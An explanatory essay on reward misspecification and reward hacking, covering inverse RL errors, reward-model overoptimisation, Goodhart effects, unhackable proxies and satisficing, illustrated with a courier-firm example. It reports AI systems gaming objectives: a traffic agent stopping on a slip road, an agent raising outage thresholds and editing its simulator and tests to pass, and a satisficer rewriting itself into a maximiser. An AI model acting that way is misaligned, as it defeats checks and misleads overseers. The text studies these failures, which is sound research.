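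The behavioural model usually has to come from a source other than the observations used to learn the reward. A driver who always turns right may want to go right, or may want to go left and consistently get it wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the same data.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses what happens when the behavioural model is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

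An error in β does no harm, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. An algorithm with the wrong β infers a reward that has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly.

An error in the discount factor can be much worse. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a person can go directly to a destination for a reward of 5, or take a detour that gives 990 on the first leg and −1,000 on the second. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, the detour is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the person goes directly. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 values the detour at 990 − 980 = 10. Under that assumption, a person with this reward would take the detour, so the algorithm rules out the person's true reward when the person goes directly.

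Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. No guarantee on the distance between the true and inferred rewards can then be lower than 0.5. They prove the same for errors about how the environment works. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. These two rewards are equally good explanations of the person's behaviour:

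| Where the step ends up | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Above right or below right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Above left or below left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a step to the right earns an average of 1 and a step to the left earns −1. But if an algorithm assumes that the grid isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

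Small errors in the observed behaviour can also make the inferred reward wrong. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help, because a reward can contain large bonuses that cancel out, as potential-based bonuses do, while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of awkward rewards is enough to prove them. The detour example needs rewards of about 1,000 to overturn a preference worth 5. If the rewards for the two legs were 99 and −100, the detour would be worth 0 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 at 0.98, and both predictions would be correct. Skalse and Abate suggest that searching only among plausible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is one of the plausible ones. Their theorems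 don't establish how large the error would be for a typical person.

They also suggest adding other kinds of data, as Ibarz and colleagues did when they combined demonstrations with human judgements. Their agent was the one that stopped at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so combining sources doesn't always solve the problem.

### Low error and high regret

A reward model can predict well on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the courier firm sends auditors on 1,000 trips chosen at random and trains a model to predict each plan's true score, which counts each braking event as 4.5 minutes. As before, the true scores run from 50 for plan C to 91 for plan D, and lower is better. The model predicts the scores of A, B and C exactly but predicts 28 for D. Drivers use D on only 1% of trips, so the model's average error is 0.63 minutes. If the firm then chooses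 the plan with the lowest predicted score, it gets D, the worst of the four, and its regret is 91 − 50 = 41 minutes.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data include every state and action with nonzero probability. In the courier example, plan D can't beat C unless the errors on the two plans add up to at least 41 minutes. Even if all of this error is on D, which makes up 1% of trips, the average error is at least 0.41 minutes. A model with a lower average error therefore won't choose D.

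A problem arises when we fix the acceptable error in advance. Suppose a bad policy uses only states and actions whose total share of the data is smaller than that error, measured as a fraction of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model can then meet the target and still rank the bad policy best. For example, if drivers used plan D on 0.1% of trips, an average error of 0.041 minutes would be enough for this to happen. The theorem shows only that such a reward model exists, not that training would produce it.

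They found similar problems when the training procedure keeps the new policy close to the old one, as RLHF usually does. It subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of answers are from the original ones. Gans derives the standard result that the best policy is then

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/λ)

Gans gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer's reward is 0.6 times its true chance of being acceptable plus 0.4 times its score on a feature that raters happened to like.

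| Answer | Original probability | Chance of being acceptable | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would pass most tests. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 over the original model's answers. In pairs of different answers drawn from that model, the better answer has the higher reward 92% of the time. But the worst answer of all has the highest reward. The original model's answers are acceptable 74% of the time. Training with λ = 0.05 raises this to 86%, while training with λ = 0.005 lowers it to 55%. As λ gets smaller still, the rate approaches 40%.

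### Collecting data where the policy might go

Recent papers describe the missing data in terms of coverage. For a policy that always chooses the same option, the coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that option's share of the data. It is about 5 for plan C and 100 for plan D. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary for any method that selects among a language model's answers using an imperfect reward model. One such method is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

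*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares two ways of using a learned reward. A greedy policy takes the option with the highest predicted reward, so its guarantee depends on how well the data cover every option that might be predicted best. A pessimistic policy lowers the predicted reward of options with little data, and its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

A simple form of pessimism for the courier firm would be to add 100/√n minutes to the predicted score of a plan with n audited trips. Plan D, with 10 trips, then goes from 28 to 59.6, and plan C, with 190, goes from 50 to 57.3, so the firm chooses C. If it adds only 50/√n, D scores 43.8 and C scores 53.6, so it chooses D. *Pointwise or Pairwise* acknowledges that choosing how much to add is hard, because a bound that covers the worst case can be too crude.

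The firm could also collect more data about D. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret using the reward's error on the labelled answers and a coverage factor. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the method selects answers to label to try to cover the policies training might produce. An auditor following this approach would ride with more of the drivers who use plan D. But more data helps only if the labels are right. A thousand extra trips with the sensors off and no auditor on board would make the firm more confident that D scores 28.

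### How well a reward model teaches

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, which is how often they pick the answer that people prefer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still lead to arbitrarily slow improvement. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 put three answers in the same order as rewards of 0.001, 0 and −0.001, but the second set provides a much weaker training signal. A less accurate model with larger differences between its rewards can raise the true reward faster. Accuracy still matters because more accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

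Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model does in best-of-N selection. Its performance in RLHF also depends on whether it comes from the same family of models as the system being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated negatively with improvement in reinforcement learning, while accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted improvement much better. These results are compatible because best-of-N only chooses among the original model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives.

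Many newer reward models are language models that write out a judgement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges with 4 billion parameters before and after they were trained to judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the system that learned from the trained judge reached a peak rating of 961, and the one that learned from the untrained judge peaked at 476. When the judges reasoned first, the system with the trained judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the system with the untrained judge was at 542. Which judge looks better can therefore depend on when the system's training stops. In another experiment in the paper, the judge with the highest test accuracy was not the best one to train with.

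A judge that compares answers also needs a way to turn its verdicts into rewards. *EnGRICH* (2026) runs a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses, and spaces the rewards evenly by rank, so five ranks get rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This avoids very small differences between rewards, but the best of five bad answers gets the same reward as the best of five good ones.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

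A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. For a message about a late parcel, the courier firm might give 3 points for a new delivery time, 1 for an apology and 4 for not promising a refund that the firm doesn't offer. An answer that gives a new time and apologises but promises a refund gets 4 out of 8.

Unlike a reward model fitted to comparisons, a rubric shows how many points each criterion is worth, and the firm can change the points without collecting new judgements. But a rubric is still a weighted sum, and it can leave things out. The one above, for example, gives full marks to a message with a made-up delivery time. The firm could add a criterion for accuracy, but the judge would then need access to the delivery schedule.

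Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known one or running code against tests. This avoids the errors that come from predicting people's opinions, but the program can also be wrong if, say, its tests are broken. The resulting score also doesn't reflect anything the program doesn't check, such as whether the reasoning behind a correct answer makes sense.

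Someone still has to decide how many points each result gets. *MiniOpt* (2026) trained a model to formulate and solve optimisation problems, with a reward of 2 for a correct solution, −1.5 for a partly correct one and −2 for invalid output. Changing the values to 2, 0 and −1 gave a noticeably higher reward at the end of training but nearly the same accuracy. The higher reward is expected, because the new values penalise errors less. A model that is correct half the time and partly correct otherwise averages 0.25 under the first scheme and 1 under the second. With values of 1, −1 and −1, accuracy fell by 2.25%, because partly correct solutions scored the same as invalid output and the model got no reward for progressing from one to the other.

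A check on the final result also gives little guidance about a task with many steps. *RLAnything* (2026) trains a reward model, which scores individual steps, alongside the system it teaches. In tests on computer tasks, the reward model alone gave a stronger learning signal than a check on the outcome. Rewarding steps can bring back the problem of rewarding a means as if it were an end, so it matters whether the step scores are right. *RLAnything* checked them against the majority vote of a stronger language model, a comparison that would not reveal mistakes both models make.

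Training can still fail badly when the reward looks reasonable. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

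## Maximising an imperfect objective

A flaw in an objective does harm only if the search finds a plan that scores well because of it. Suppose the courier firm counts each braking event as 3 minutes. Plans A, B and C then score 60, 56 and 50, and a search that finds only these three picks C, which has the lowest score. A search that also finds plan D picks D, because its recorded score is 28, although its actual score is 70.

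### How a search applies pressure

Optimisation pressure is how far a procedure moves behaviour away from its starting point towards higher scores. Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to vary the pressure. Suppose the firm draws n of its drivers' present trips at random and adopts the plan with the best recorded score. On average, it gets these results (lower scores are better):

| Trips compared (n) | Chance of choosing D | Recorded score | Actual score |
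|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 3% | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| 9 | 9% | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 36.1 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28.0 | 70.0 |

The recorded score keeps improving as n increases, but the actual score is best at n = 9, and from n = 43 onwards the firm would do better to pick a trip at random.

Researchers usually measure the pressure by KL divergence, which is the sum, over all options, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of (new probability / old probability). If every driver switches to plan A, which half of them already use, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. It is 1.66 if they all switch to C and 4.61 if they all switch to D.

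For best-of-n sampling, there is a simple formula if no two options tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n options and keeps the one with the highest score. If ties are negligible, an option that beats a fraction u of the others becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was in a single draw. The KL divergence from the original distribution is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

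Reinforcement learning changes a system's policy in small steps. The system tries some actions, training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, and the system tries again with the changed policy. Because each step starts where the last one ended, training can reach behaviour that the original policy almost never produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the KL divergence from the original policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n.

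KL divergence doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. If plan D's share rises from 1% to 10% and the other plans shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.14, much less than it would be if every driver switched to A. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot at a low KL divergence, and that a large change can be unrelated to the reward.

### Errors in high scores

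An option with a very high score has usually been lucky. Suppose each score is the option's true value plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0. The average true value of an option with score s is then

s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If true values and errors have equal variance, half of any score is error, on average. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The selected option is worse on average than its score suggests, but searching more options still finds a better one.

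This can change if large errors are much more common than large true values. Suppose the error is above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above 10 then happen 1% of the time, while true values above 10 practically never happen. An option that scores 10 has an average true value of about 0.3, and one that scores 100 has an average of about 0.03. As we search harder and find higher scores, the average true value of the option we pick approaches that of one picked at random.

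In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In the example above, the probability of choosing an option with an error over a million is one in a trillion. If a policy raises that probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 and the average true value hardly changes. When errors are "light-tailed", meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

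The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Normally distributed errors in the score that are unrelated to the true value can't explain why the true value sometimes falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to reward models scoring answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may give higher scores to longer answers even when they are far too long. Length might also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it.

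A system can also manipulate the measure deliberately, as the drivers do when they turn off the sensors. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

### Sudden failures in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied whether more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Five of these rewards led to policies with a low true reward, and in four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly as the models got larger.

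In one traffic simulation, an AI system controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small models joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Stopping can score higher than joining. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, the other nine drive at 30 and the average rises to 27, although the tenth car never completes its journey.

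One of the four rewards that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly did harm. Three of the four that replaced or left out something important did harm, as did the ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road. Nine rewards are too few to tell which kind of mistake is worse.

It is also debatable whether the low true reward in one case meant a worse result. Larger models kept diabetic patients safer by giving them more insulin, but Pan and colleagues defined the true reward so that it rose as the patient's expected costs fell. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many patients would presumably pay for extra insulin to avoid an emergency, even if it costs more than it saves.

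Greater capability didn't always lower the true reward. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting little, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger models survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. When they used a different reward in *Riverraid*, the true reward rose early in training and then fell, but they didn't count that reward among the five harmful ones.

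The flawed rewards usually had a strong positive correlation with the true ones early in training and, to a lesser extent, for the trained policies. A designer who checked the correlation before training would have had little reason to worry.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold scores.

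If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. The gain returns to zero at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers, so best-of-n sampling gets worse slowly as n grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

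Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods were more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

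Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues didn't find that larger policies exploited the proxy more. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a sudden change like those in the traffic simulation. A larger model can also do more harm when its extra ability makes a new trick possible, such as holding a car on a slip road, and the increase from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters may not have made one possible.

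Some later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, as judged by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

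Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, raising K can't help without more data. The data term grows slowly. If p = 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the average gain by 37%.

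They tested this over the same range of M, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, with the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and M itself only 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from √log M. For the two larger proxies, √log M did significantly better when the comparisons had no noise. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels.

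Aouad and colleagues also simulated training with a KL penalty by assigning new probabilities to existing answers. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human judgements, and they list both as future work.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however hard we optimise it. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

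J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total. If no such pair exists, a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never be worse in truth.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room.

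This changes when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.4, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every Markov decision process. If we allow all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones. A finite set of policies that don't all behave alike always has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but a designer would still have to find it.

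The definition is strict because it counts harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking. They also mention alternatives to maximising a reward, including quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring options in a trusted distribution.

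*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This requirement is much weaker and perhaps more useful, since it mainly tests whether optimising the repaired reward would make things worse than they are now.

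### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to convey about what people want before a very capable system could safely maximise the result. Their theorem concerns fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. True rewards range from −1 to 1, and the bound depends on three numbers:

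- V is the safety threshold. An average true reward below V counts as catastrophic.
- b is a baseline for a system whose objective has nothing to do with what people want. It is the system's average true reward plus half the standard deviation.
- p is attainability, the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The bound uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

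To reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about the true reward, in bits:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

With V = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the part in square brackets is 2.33, so the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that all outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. For the system to have an even chance of choosing a safe outcome, the highest-ranked outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits per group, or about 2.33 million bits in total.

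An answer to "which of these two is better?" provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million answers. But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel, and language models learn from far more text than that. Attainability affects the bound most. If p is one in a trillion, the bound is 2.3 trillion bits, whereas lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises it only to 9 million.

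Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also changes the simulator so that its code still passes, much as recent coding agents have changed their unit tests. A designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but couldn't list every possible trick in advance. In this example, an outcome is the agent's whole future history. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

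The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and the bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, because similar outcomes may be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, a group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

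The bound depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable together or independently. Suppose each group has a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. "The lights stay on" covers a huge number of possible histories, and a capable system could nearly always bring about at least one of them, so independence seems closer to the truth for broad goals like this one. This is less clear for a goal that includes everything people would object to.

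The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are unrelated to what is attainable. Ordinary actions can still be mostly safe, but good outcomes can't be favoured across the full range of what a capable system could bring about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same three researchers, gives reasons to think the present state of the world reflects what people want. People have improved their surroundings, and evolution has suited them to the air they breathe. If this also makes good outcomes easier to reach, the assumption fails and the bound no longer applies as it stands. However, a very capable system may be able to reach so many other outcomes that this advantage hardly matters.

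Aouad and colleagues use a model similar to that of Marklund and colleagues but reach a milder conclusion. When their proxy is the average true reward given the data, optimising it too hard stops producing gains but does no damage, because their starting policy is no better than choosing a suitable answer at random. Marklund and colleagues start from a world that is much better than a random attainable outcome, so there is far more to lose. The milder model seems better suited to a chatbot choosing among ordinary answers, and the more pessimistic one to a system that can rearrange its surroundings.

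Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. However little information the designer can convey, optimising some proxy at some level of pressure improves on the best policy chosen without any information, provided that some of the equally promising policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show that a given proxy has a safe level of pressure, or how to find one. Their results concern systems that maximise a fixed objective and leave open whether a system that stops learning before people use it behaves this way.

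### Stopping early and staying close to the start

One way to limit the pressure is to stop training before the true reward falls, but it is hard to know when to stop. The courier firm's recorded score keeps improving after n = 9, so the firm would have to measure actual braking to find the best stopping point. Relying on the trend in true reward is also risky, because the true reward fell suddenly in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations.

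Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL limit at roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by about 2.3 nats. This gives a sense of how fast to raise the limit, but a designer usually won't know p and so can't calculate the limit itself.

Another way to limit over-optimisation is to penalise KL divergence during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

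For the courier firm, a KL penalty works worse than best-of-n sampling. Gans's formula gives the best policy under the penalty if we treat each recorded score as a negative reward. At λ = 20, D's share rises from 1% to 4% and the average actual score improves from 57.0 to 56.7, about the best possible with any λ. At λ = 10, D's share is 14% and the average actual score is 57.4, worse than the current 57.0.

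Best-of-n sampling reached 52.5 at n = 9, even though it moved further from the drivers' present habits than the penalty did at λ = 10 (a KL divergence of 1.17 compared with 0.33). Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the penalty method also responds to their size. D's recorded score is 22 minutes better than C's, but C's is only 6 minutes better than B's.

Staying close to the original policy can rule out improvements even when the proxy is right. If only one driver in a thousand used an excellent new route, moving everyone to it would require a KL divergence of 6.9, more than moving everyone to D would. If nobody used it yet, the KL divergence would be infinite. The limit treats rare good plans and rare bad ones the same, and it preserves the flaws in the original policy.

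The designer can also keep correcting the proxy as behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model in k equal rounds would add βd × ln k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4, the total gain in gold score would rise from 1.8 with one round to 4 with four. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up across rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Marklund and colleagues also recommend continual feedback, and suggest that a system could ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

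## Aiming for good enough instead of the best

Stopping early and staying close to the start both restrain a system that is still trying to maximise. A designer can also ask for less than the maximum. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level, called its aspiration level. People want satisficers for three different reasons.

A designer may settle for a good enough option because searching for the best one would take too much time or computation. The aim may also be a threshold, as when a van needs enough charge to get back to the depot and has no use for more. Or the designer may not trust the objective enough to want the system to look for extreme scores.

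These reasons can conflict. Faster computers make searching quicker, so there is less need to satisfice to save effort. But a faster search is also more likely to find something like plan D, which makes satisficing more important if the objective is flawed.

### When to stop searching

Herbert Simon made the argument from search costs in two papers, in 1955 and 1956. He wanted a theory of choice suited to the information and computing power that people and animals have. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), the 1955 paper proposed judging outcomes by whether they do well relative to some threshold. The 1956 paper introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging.

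The stopping rule is to examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches the aspiration level. Suppose the courier firm is looking for a new route. Each route would save it between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely, and testing a route costs £2.

| Aspiration level | Average number of tests | Cost of tests | Average saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 2 | £4 | £75 | £71 |
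| £80 | 5 | £10 | £90 | £80 |
| £98 | 50 | £100 | £99 | −£1 |

The best level is £80. If the firm already has a route that saves £80, another test has a 20% chance of finding a better one, which would save £10 more on average. The test is therefore worth £2, exactly what it costs.

A firm that knows all this can calculate the best level and maximise its net gain by satisficing. Simon was more interested in people who don't know how good the other options are. He suggested that their aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

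Searching is harder when each test gives a noisy result. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They have to try each option often enough to learn about it, but every try of a poor one loses reward. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. For any method that works well on all such problems, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries.

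Reverdy and colleagues replace the goal of finding the best option with that of finding one whose average reward is at least a threshold M, with a tolerated chance of error δ. Choosing an option adds to regret only if its average reward m is below M and the system is not more than 1 − δ sure that the option is good enough. Each such choice adds M − m. If δ is 0, the system never stops exploring and regret still grows without limit. If δ is above 0, the system can settle on an option after a finite time, and total regret can stay bounded.

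The number of tries needed is roughly proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the gap between the threshold and the options near it. Halving the gap takes about four times as many tries, while reducing δ from 10% to 1% doubles the number.

Part of this gain comes from how Reverdy and colleagues define regret. Under their definition, if δ is 10%, a system that has wrongly become 95% sure that a bad option is good enough incurs no further regret, although it keeps getting poor rewards. The definition also leaves out the reward lost by ignoring an option much better than M.

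Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give a rule that makes this loss easy to see. The system always chooses the option with the highest value of

number of tries × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over 7 tries and another 0.6 over 2. At an aspiration level of 0.7, neither is good enough. Their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the system tries the less familiar one. At a level of 0.3, both are good enough. Their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the system stays with the familiar one. If the averages are accurate, it then gets 0.2 less per try than it would from the other option, or 200 less over a thousand tries.

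They prove that the system eventually settles on an option above its level, if there is one. If the level lies halfway between the best and second-best options, only the best option is good enough, and their analysis puts a finite limit on ordinary regret. They acknowledge that this second proof relies on approximations, although their simulations support it. Setting the level there requires knowing something about the rewards in advance.

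A threshold can apply to each outcome instead of the average. Suppose the firm promises delivery within 60 minutes. One route takes 45 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 20, and another takes 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the times are normally distributed, the firm keeps its promise 77% of the time on the first route and 98% on the second, even though the second is slower on average.

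### Several plans can be good enough

Now suppose the firm satisfices because it doesn't trust its objective. It accepts any plan that takes at most 50 minutes and has at most 4 recorded braking events. Plans B, C and D qualify, and only A fails. Unlike a maximiser, the satisficer doesn't have to choose D, but its rule still allows D.

The result depends on how the system searches. If we again count each braking event as 3 minutes, the drivers' current habits average an actual score of 57, where lower is better.

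- If the firm checks the fastest plans first, it takes D, which has an actual score of 70.
- If it picks one of the three acceptable plans with equal probability, the average is 58.7, slightly worse than now.
- If it draws from the drivers' present trips until it finds an acceptable one, it gets D only 2% of the time and the average is 54.

A threshold therefore gives little protection by itself. The last method does better because drivers rarely use D.

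### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) treats the lack of a rule for choosing among acceptable options as a safety problem. It describes a system that makes paperclips and meets its goal when the expected number is at least nine. A 90% chance of ten is enough, so the system doesn't need to fill the universe with paperclips or endlessly recount the ones it has.

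But a satisficer that can rewrite its own program could reach its level by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected number of paperclips is at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position, because the satisficer sometimes takes a worse option. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish maximisers. Rewriting itself may also be easier for the satisficer than working out a complicated plan. Unless something rules out this change, Armstrong thinks we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

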